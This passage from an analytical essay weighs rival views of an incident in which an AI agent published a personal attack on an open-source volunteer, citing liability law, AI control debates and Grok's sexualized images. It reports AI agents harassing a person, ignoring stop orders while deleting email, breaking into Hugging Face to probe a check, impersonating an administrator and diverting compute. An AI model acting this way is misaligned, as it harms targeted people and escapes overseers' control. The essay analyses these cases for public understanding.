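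The view also requires a tendency to act against people, which greater ability doesn't obviously produce. A more capable model might be better at finding ways to hurt someone who is in its way, but it might also be better at understanding that its operator would not want it to. MJ Rathbun's instructions included a rule against being an "asshole", and a model with better judgement might have seen that writing 1,100 words about a volunteer's insecurities would break it.

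### Krueger's other cases

Krueger's article appeared in the business magazine Fortune on 27 March 2026. He groups the attack on Shambaugh with two other incidents and writes that "Three in three weeks is a pattern." He dates the rejection of the agent's code to three weeks before the article, but it happened more than six weeks before. The error doesn't affect the substance of any of the cases, but the incidents were more spread out than he suggests. Three incidents are also weak evidence of how common such behavior is, since hundreds of thousands of people have the software.

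The first of the other two involved Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended. By Krueger's account, she had told her agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored repeated instructions to stop, until she did "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". The agent later said it had broken her instruction, although an agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behavior.

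Yue's case fits most of the six premises poorly. The agent didn't treat her as an obstacle or pressure her, and she was watching and managed to shut it down. In one respect, though, her case is closer to loss of control than the attack on Shambaugh was. MJ Rathbun's operator never told it to stop, so nobody knows whether it would have obeyed. Yue, who works on this problem for a living, did tell her agent to stop, and it carried on. If it had been doing something faster or harder to reverse than deleting email, she might have shut it down too late.

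In the second case, a Chinese AI agent reportedly diverted computing power from the system it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Safety researchers have long worried about this behavior because money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a system might gather them without being asked. But Krueger himself writes that "we have no idea why" the agent did it, and calls the researchers' public explanation confusing. He complains, fairly, that AI developers have no duty to report such incidents or to let outsiders investigate them. While the cause remains unknown, the case isn't evidence that the attack on Shambaugh had the same cause.

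In all three incidents, an agent did something its user apparently didn't want. This supports Krueger's claim that such behavior has moved out of the laboratory. But the category is much broader than coercion, since it would also include an agent that booked the wrong flight.

Willison mentions an incident more like Shambaugh's, in which the agents of a project called AI Village wasted prominent open-source developers' time by sending them unwanted "acts of kindness" in December 2025. Willison thought the attack on Shambaugh was significantly worse, because AI Village's agents weren't damaging anyone's reputation to get code accepted. In about two months, agents had gone from pestering open-source developers to publicly attacking one. Nothing suggests that greater ability caused the change, since any language model of the time could write either kind of message. The instructions and the personality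 file are more likely explanations.

### The Bing threats of 2023

Krueger's best example is from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University. The chatbot wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and said it could expose and ruin him. Krueger recalls that most people weren't too worried because they knew the chatbot couldn't do any of it, but he says that now it can.

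The argument from scale is clearest when a model gains the means to act. A chatbot that replies in a window can produce a threat but can't carry it out. A similar model with a web browser, a place to publish and permission to use them can turn the same kind of text into action. The most obvious difference between Lazar's conversation and Shambaugh's experience was what the software had access to.

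The comparison has limits. "Now it can" covers more than MJ Rathbun did, since the agent exposed and tried to discredit someone but did not blackmail or hack him. Krueger doesn't say what Lazar had typed before the threats, and people have often steered chatbots into saying alarming things. No one knows whether the two systems worked the same way internally. They are three years apart, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies. The two cases do show that a harmless-looking tendency can start to matter when somebody connects the model to tools, even if the model itself has not improved.

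### Amodei's claim about ability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most prominent version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. His example was the break-in at Hugging Face that summer by agents OpenAI was testing. Amodei (2026) concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a swarm of more capable agents with "a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage".

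Amodei's claim concerns how one group of agents behaved in one incident, and what a more capable group could have done if it had behaved the same way. He also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He does not say that current models in general are misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe and lack only the ability.

He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He suggests the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be hundreds of times California's threshold and would also meet OpenAI's much higher bar for "severe harm". Such a botnet would also make the fifth premise true in a way that it wasn't in February, because a botnet runs on other people's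 machines and has no single owner who can switch it off.

Some evidence suggests that limited ability had held earlier models back. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same barrier in the test environment and given up. The later models did more damage. The older models may have had the same inclination but less skill, as Amodei's argument requires, or the newer models may have been more persistent, in which case the inclination had changed too.

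The agents in Amodei's example attacked computers rather than harassing anyone, and no maintainer was blocking them. His essay supports the general idea that the same misconduct does more harm in a stronger system, but anyone who applies it to MJ Rathbun still has to show that the misconduct is the same.

### A shared description and a shared cause

The view is most open to criticism for assuming that the February incident and the takeover that some researchers fear would have the same cause. Both can be described as an AI system acting against a person who was in its way, but events that fit the same description can have different causes, just as a cough can come from a cold or from lung cancer. If the causes differ, a more severe version of the failure behind the February incident would not produce a takeover.

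Shambaugh's own explanation provides much of the support for this objection. If the agent was only playing the role described in its file, the attack differed from the takeover that researchers fear, in which a system would work steadily towards a goal and remove people because they might interfere. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, apologized on the same day. One of Theahura's readers was "perversely comforted" by how human the incident was, and worried less about failures that people understand than about ones they don't.

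Theahura replies that the cause of a model's behavior matters less than the tools it has. A model with access to a bank account can take the money even if it is only playing a villain. Shambaugh adds that if an agent can drift into an attack by editing its own personality file, somebody could easily produce the same behavior on purpose. In a comment that Theahura quotes, he calls accidental drift worse than deliberate steering. People who hold this view can also point to the blackmail in Anthropic's laboratory tests.

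Theahura's reply rebuts the view that an agent must have real malice to be dangerous, but it is weaker as an argument for catastrophe. A single outburst can empty a bank account, whereas taking over a large part of the internet and keeping it would probably require many steps toward the same goal. A character that apologizes the same day is unlikely to carry those out. A stronger model might stay in a role for longer, but the February case isn't evidence of this, because the agent attacked one person once and then went back to submitting code.

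Krueger would answer that nobody can say that the causes differ. He writes that AI systems are "grown" through something like trial and error, and that researchers don't understand how the resulting systems work. This lack of understanding is a good reason not to dismiss the incident, but it is equally a reason not to be confident that the incident and a future takeover would have the same cause.

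Krueger and Amodei both expect misconduct to do more damage as systems become more capable, but they disagree about whether the misconduct has to continue. Krueger doesn't expect any amount of investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He describes the industry's plan as rolling the dice, and he wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced through control of the chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explicitly rejects the comparison to dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, better ways of looking inside models and a willingness to hold them back can make the risks very small, and he wants to slow development so that this work can keep up. Krueger campaigns for a halt and Amodei runs a company that sells the technology, so each has a stake in his answer. If Amodei is right, developers can prevent the assumption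 of "a similar level of misalignment" from holding in more capable systems.

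## The view that this is ordinary misuse with a person responsible

Krueger and Amodei both locate the danger in the model, but many people who read about the February attack blamed the person running the agent. That person gave the agent a combative personality, a website and a GitHub account, told it to answer people without asking first, and left it running for six days after it had attacked someone. On this view, that is ordinary negligence and gives no evidence about whether machines will escape human control.

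When the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the story in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader named Daniel Feenberg replied that the human should bear the blame, because an AI can't take responsibility for anything "any more than a typewriter can". A commenter on Hacker News thought a person who wrote the attack and a person who only let it go out would be "equally responsible either way". In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) complains that using the word "rogue" for that summer's incidents at AI companies makes for good headlines but treats software as a person and obscures the issues that matter.

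"Misuse" is an imprecise word here, because it implies intent and Shambaugh gives only a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack. But the view requires only that the operator was careless, which the operator came close to admitting in their statement. Even Shambaugh, who thinks the agent probably acted by itself, says that if the operator wrote most of the personality file, the attack was a predictable result of "negligence / apathy". The view therefore holds under both of the likelier explanations, which is an advantage when so few of the facts are settled.

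Simple precautions would probably have prevented the attack. One reader of Shambaugh's fourth post pointed out that if the agent had needed approval to publish, the attack would have stayed in a queue as a draft. Another noticed that the agent's only safety rules were in its personality file, and nothing enforced them. Both readers were advertising their own agent software, but they seem to be right.

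### Liability and the leash

Seth Lazar, the philosopher whom Bing's chatbot threatened in 2023, compares running an agent to walking a dog. An owner can reasonably let a dog off the leash only if it is well trained and comes when called. MJ Rathbun's operator had little idea how the agent would treat strangers and told it to deal with them on its own. Lit Hub's *Stop Anthropomorphizing Lines of Code* similarly compares Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to an aggressive dog whose owner let it loose. It rejects the comparison with Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

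California has already put part of this view into law. Under *AB 316*, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. The privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives defamatory content as an example of the harms the law covers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill as premature and likely to stifle innovation. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee still passed it 12 to 0.

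AB 316 removes one defense, but according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. MJ Rathbun's operator could try all three. Theahura's remark that the personality file was "very tame" would help the operator argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The operator could also blame the companies whose models the agent used, and it would be hard to establish which model wrote the post.

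Shambaugh would have a more basic problem in court, because he no longer thinks the post was libelous. He also lives in Colorado, and nobody knows where the operator lives, so California's law might not apply. The operator could be clearly to blame and still owe him nothing. Liability works best when a victim can show a substantial loss, and much harassment causes distress without one.

### Finding the owner

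The legal scholar Noam Kolt objects that nobody can enforce liability while agents can't be traced to their owners. A dog is usually close to its owner, and neighbors tend to know whose it is, but an agent can attack someone on another continent from an account with an invented name. Shambaugh wrote in his first post that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it "in theory". The operator in his case came forward voluntarily and anonymously.

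It might have been possible to trace the operator. Shambaugh found a few clues about the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A court could probably have learned more by ordering GitHub to hand over the account's records. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and someone who has lost no money has little reason to start one. Another Hacker News commenter predicted that neither agents' owners nor the companies selling the agents would accept the blame, and that victims would have to cope alone.

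Someone in the same discussion proposed that every agent should announce whom it speaks for, and that people should treat that person as responsible. Someone else worried about the loss of anonymity online and suggested requiring signatures only where they matter, such as on proposed code changes. A name alone would not be enough, because agents can forge names. Moody describes OpenAI's agents using an old German wiki as a message board and posing as one of its administrators by replacing a Latin "e" in the administrator's username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.

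The problem is harder when the model runs on a private machine. A company that sells access to its model has a record of the customer and can close the account. MJ Rathbun's operator had weakened this safeguard by switching between providers. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home has no provider, so only that person can switch it off.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is a reason to collect incident reports independently of the big AI companies. By early 2026, they write, people had downloaded and deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running locally could power a worm (a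 program that copies itself from one device to the next) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Tracing an attack by such a worm might lead only to another victim's computer.

Knowing the owner doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, either. It was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in late September that the federal government had not opened an investigation into the company's incidents, which seemed to him possibly illegal (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, 2026). If the government is slow to pursue a large company over a break-in, it is even less likely to pursue an unknown hobbyist over a blog post.

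### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a general theory that supports this view of the incident, though it predates the incident by almost a year. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also apply the word "normal" to electricity and the internet, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

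Narayanan and Kapoor ask what makes companies careful to prevent accidents. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and the companies have arguably neglected safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. Harassment by anonymous agents looks more like the social media case, so their own theory gives a reason to take Kolt's objection seriously.

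They expect misuse to continue however well developers train their models, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone's password. The criminal might use a model to scan social media profiles, pick out targets and write a persuasive message, and each of these tasks is innocent by itself. The main defenses therefore have to be outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

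This argument fits harassment less well. Nothing filters a stranger's website before people read it, so the equivalent defenses would be for hosts to take pages down quickly and for employers not to trust a chatbot's account of an applicant. The model also had more context than in the phishing example, since an agent that has researched a volunteer and is writing 1,100 words about his insecurities has most of the information it needs to recognize a personal attack.

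Narayanan and Kapoor accept that everyday misalignment happens, such as a chatbot producing toxic text. If MJ Rathbun acted without orders, its attack would probably count as an everyday case too, so their theory doesn't require it to be misuse. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative," meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question.

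"AI as Normal Technology" casts doubt on the catastrophic scenario by arguing that organizations are likely to test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, the result, according to the paper, would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". MJ Rathbun's operator didn't shut down or redesign the agent for six days. But nobody had given the agent anything more consequential than a website and a GitHub account, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

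### Why drastic measures could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to precaution because AI's risks are difficult to identify before people use it. But they acknowledge that liability has problems too, since the cause of a harm is often unclear and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing to limit any damage that occurs. Examples include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

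"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licenses, export controls or bans on downloadable models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If most applications relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders could also lose access to tools that determined attackers would build anyway.

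In May 2026, in a newsletter that shares the essay's name, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) added that such measures burden people who have done nothing wrong. A ban on open models, for example, would affect everyone who runs one for good reasons, just to restrain a few owners like MJ Rathbun's. They also pointed out that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly even though the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

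The newsletter also clarifies that their argument that AI will change the economy slowly does not apply to misuse. That argument rests on the time organizations take to adopt new tools, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization. Protection against misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For harassment, attackers seem to have the advantage at present, because an agent can write an accusation in minutes, while Shambaugh spent hours drafting his reply.

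### How the two authors changed their view

The summer's incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise parts of their theory of AI as normal technology. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they look for a middle ground between AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a failure of alignment, and security professionals, who mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. They consider the incidents primarily a security problem and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They say known methods of control, meaning ways to restrict and monitor an agent whatever its inclinations, would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

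But they sound more worried than they did in 2025. They thought then that risks came mainly from using AI rather than developing it. They now say they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are building and testing models. They had also written that automated bug-finding tends to favor defenders, but now think it plausible that more capable agents will shift the balance toward attackers. They call for urgent action on this and say that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved.

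They also admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". This admission matters most for the February case. OpenAI failed to take those precautions despite having a security team and a great deal to lose, so we should expect less caution from a hobbyist who replies to an agent in five to ten words.

They still think dangerous behavior will be noticed before it becomes disastrous. The summer's agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, so the public learned about them early and reacted fiercely. MJ Rathbun, which published a log of its own attack, fits this pattern well.

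### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered the original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group predicts that AI systems will start improving themselves within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to defeat ordinary safeguards. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, mostly because it gives people time to find something better.

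In its reply, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is usually enough unless the attacker is Mossad, in which case nothing is. The group points out that people who face hostile spies also worry about their own staff's loyalty. It compares relying on control to trusting a secure web connection against Mossad, and says it would rather "avoid having Mossad want to kill us in the first place".

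It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focused too much on careful institutions such as hospitals, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Its example is a July 2025 update to Grok, after which the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people continued to rely on it for facts. On "speculative" risks, the group says forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, and recalls people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions.

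The point about aggressive adopters has held up well. MJ Rathbun's operator is a good example, and Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded much the same about AI companies. But the February case can't test the prediction about self-improving AI, because MJ Rathbun posted a broken link to its own attack, which puts it firmly among Mickens's "everyone else". The AI Futures Project could accept that liability and supervision are the right response to agents like this one and still expect those measures to fail later. The group calls Kapoor and Narayanan perhaps 75% allies, and both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

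### Whether blaming the owner settles the matter

Feenberg's comparison with a typewriter and Lazar's with a dog both place the blame on a person, but they imply different things about the machine. A typewriter prints only what somebody types, while a dog can bite without being told to, which is why owners need leashes. Anyone who accepts the comparison with a dog therefore accepts that an agent can do something nobody asked for.

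The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a company can be at fault even when its agents do something nobody asked them to do. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning and would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running them during the tests. That was the company's fault. Investigators who examined about 1,300 transcripts found that the agents broke in to learn about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to break in, and the company's negligence doesn't explain why they did.

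The same applies to MJ Rathbun. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, the typewriter comparison is roughly right, and the case has little to do with control. If they only wrote "you respond, dont ask me", they are still to blame, but the agent could have answered politely, argued about the code or moved to another project. It could be fair to assign blame as if the operator had authorized whatever came next, but we would still not know why the agent chose an attack, or whether the same models would do it again for a more careful owner.

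The view is right that the agent had not escaped its operator's control. Liability works only while owners have that control, because it gives them a reason to use it but can't help them control an agent that is too powerful for them. A company that caused a large enough catastrophe also could never pay for the damage.

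## The view that present-day abuse is grave in itself and can add up

The views so far all accept that the attack on Shambaugh did little harm in itself. People who study online abuse could agree and still object to calling automated harassment minor, because one hostile blog post about a calm, well-prepared engineer is not representative of it. Other targets have found fabricated pictures of themselves in sexual scenes or as dead bodies. Some philosophers add that many smaller harms could together cause a catastrophe.

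In most of the worst known cases, a person told an AI to produce the abuse. These cases count as automated harassment, but they are misuse and provide little evidence about whether agents will attack people unprompted.

### Sexualized images on X

The largest documented case happened on X a few weeks before MJ Rathbun's attack. X's chatbot, Grok, has a public account, and users can ask it in a reply to alter a photograph. In late December 2025 they began asking it to undress real women and children. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company owns X and makes Grok, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports, using data from an analytics company, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in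 the previous nine days.

Estimates of how many of these were sexual depend on the definition. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted men and children as well. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales to about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million images. AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of its own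 sample.

The 1.8 million figure is the safest to use because it comes from by far the largest sample and covers a narrower category. But none of these figures is a count of victims. CCDH's definition included people in swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, or determine who had consented. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves, and one person may appear in hundreds of images.

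CCDH based its estimate for children on 101 images in its sample, which it scaled up to more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and a stranger's age is hard to judge from a picture. Even 19,000 would be a shocking number for one service to publish in 11 days.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and said a week later that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, but the abuse continued. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok made an image in roughly 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those produced a sexual image of a real person without their consent. A language model first flagged 2,643 conversations, and human checking helped reduce that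 to about 1,500.

Fontana and colleagues looked for images that complied with a request to sexualize a real person, while CCDH counted any sexualized image. The gap between their 3% and CCDH's 65% therefore doesn't show that X removed most of the abuse. The Fontana study is better evidence about who the targets are. About 86% of the abusive conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Celebrities made up 24% of the targets and private individuals 23%.

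They also explain why the numbers could rise so fast. Someone who wanted an image like this used to need a special app or website, a photo of the target, a private place to generate the image and somewhere else to post it. On X, one public reply replaces all of these, and the target may see the image in the same conversation.

### What the images do to people

Samantha Smith, whom Grok users digitally undressed, told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026). Jess Davies, a campaigner who has spoken to dozens of victims of explicit deepfakes, describes finding an image of herself wearing only cling film. Another user then made three more from her profile picture with a different app, each more degrading than the last. Both women chose to speak publicly, so their accounts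 may not be typical. But Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people before Grok existed and also found isolation and broken relationships after image-based sexual abuse.

Nonconsensual intimate images are hard to remove. *Protecting People Online*, an article from MIDAS, a data science institute at the University of Michigan, warns that such images can resurface years later and affect careers and relationships. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported nonconsensual sexual content to X and saw no removals in three weeks. When they filed copyright complaints instead, X acted quickly. A victim may therefore have more success with a copyright complaint than with a report of the abuse.

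This harm can be roughly compared with the catastrophes lawmakers have in mind. If a bad week like Shambaugh's equals about 0.0005 of a death, as in the earlier worked example, then 100,000 such weeks equal the 50 deaths in California's definition. Grok would have reached that total if one in thirty of CCDH's 3 million images had caused somebody such a week. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Many celebrities will never see the pictures of themselves, while some private victims lose far more than a week.

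This would still not be a catastrophe under California's law, and anyone who agrees with Scanlon would reject adding up bad weeks to equal deaths. The comparison with extinction also barely changes. If each of the 3 million images had given somebody a bad week, the total would equal 1,500 deaths, compared with 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction. On direct harm alone, this view can show that automated abuse is comparable to a small catastrophe, but not to extinction.

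### Threats that look real

Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group. In 2025, strangers on X and other sites sent her a picture of herself hanging from a noose and another of herself on fire, screaming. Hsu (2025), in *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic*, reports that in some of the images she was wearing a blue floral dress that she owns. Other pictures showed women from the group flayed, beheaded or fed into a wood chipper. Generative AI had apparently made at least some of them.

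The threats traumatized Roper despite her years in internet activism. Shambaugh, who was also well prepared, said the attack on him didn't bother him personally. The difference probably has more to do with what each of them received than with how tough they are.

A realistic picture of a murder can make a threat more frightening, though it doesn't make the murder more likely, and fear is most of what a threat does. Some other incidents Hsu reports involve more than fear. A fake video of a student with a gun put a high school into lockdown. A lawyer in Minneapolis said that Grok had given an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into his house, sexually assaulting him and disposing of his body. If his account is right, the chatbot offered a possible attacker practical help.

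Fabricated pictures are also useful for extortion, which can work as long as the victim believes that a parent or an employer might be fooled. Hsu writes that worries about this intensified in October 2025, when OpenAI released Sora, an app that makes videos from written descriptions. In tests, the Times got it to produce what looked like a gunman in a bloody classroom and a hooded man stalking a young girl.

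### What nobody has counted

We know a fair amount about Grok because it published its images on a public account, where researchers could sample them. Agents that harass people by email, on blogs or in private messages leave no comparable collection to sample. Even Matias, who co-wrote a paper on incident reporting, asked strangers in November whether anyone was collecting cases, so there is probably no systematic count.

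General surveys can't show how much harassment AI has added. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, which MIDAS cites, 41% of American adults said they had experienced online harassment, and 25% reported severe forms such as threats or sustained abuse. Harassment was therefore already common before most people had access to tools that can write an essay or fake a photograph. A higher number in a new survey would not show how much of the increase came from AI, since some people who use Grok to humiliate a woman today would have done it by other means in 2020.

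### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Some of the best-known critics of the AI industry think abuse like this gets too little attention because people worry about the end of the world instead. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with it. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor.

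Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made the point more bluntly that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The existing dangers they list include defamation, which Shambaugh first accused MJ Rathbun of, and deepfake pornography, which Grok's users made. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, their later book *The AI Con* treats predictions of doom as clever advertising, because saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it is powerful and that the public had better trust the people who make it. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender remained more concerned about immediate risks at the start of 2026.

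They make two claims. The first is that AI will not cause extinction, which has become harder to say with confidence since agents began breaking into other companies' computers on their own initiative. The second is that talking about extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. That could be true even if the danger of extinction is real.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second claim as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

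They find little support for the links. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues were criticizing. The objections are still reasonable, but they mostly show that nobody has demonstrated a distraction, and there may still be one.

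The best test on ordinary people comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and half of those in the second experiment were British. Each participant read five headlines and the opening text of each story on one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

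If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, as critics claim, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the p-value for that drop was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to check the earlier results. Ratings there rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whatever they had read.

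This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. The ratings also let participants score every problem highly, whereas newspapers and foundations have to divide limited space and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Harassment is also not among the concerns that Hoes and Gilardi describe as most pressing to participants, which were ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses.

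Talk of extinction may not even attract much attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about cases like Roper's, although those who worry about confusing the public would probably still object.

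Governments have acted on both catastrophic risk and present-day abuse. California passed a law on catastrophic risk and another that stops people from blaming their AI in court, and the European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect this week. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under an existing law in early 2026. If Vergnolle's suspicion is right, the main obstacle for Grok's victims in Europe was weak enforcement, which has little to do with concern about superintelligence.

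### Decisive and accumulative risk

The argument about distraction rests on the premise that present harms and existential risk compete. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh denies that they are separate. She recalls Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, saying that Gebru's worries were different from his and were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks harms like those Gebru describes could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

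Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

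On this view, AI systems cause local damage in several places, for example to people's trust in the news and to the security of their devices. The damage spreads because institutions depend on each other. It also makes further damage more likely, since people who distrust the news are harder to warn about the next attack. Each round of damage leaves society less able to repair itself, and past some threshold it can no longer survive a shock that it once would have.

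Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, governments watch everybody, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices have many security flaws. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements, so governments can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

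Kasirzadeh's scenario is coherent, but its trigger is much larger than the "modest perturbation" she says could bring down a fragile society. In her example, the collapse requires an attack that would count as a catastrophe under any of the laws discussed earlier. The accumulated harms make the attack worse, but it is unclear whether they could have caused the collapse without it.

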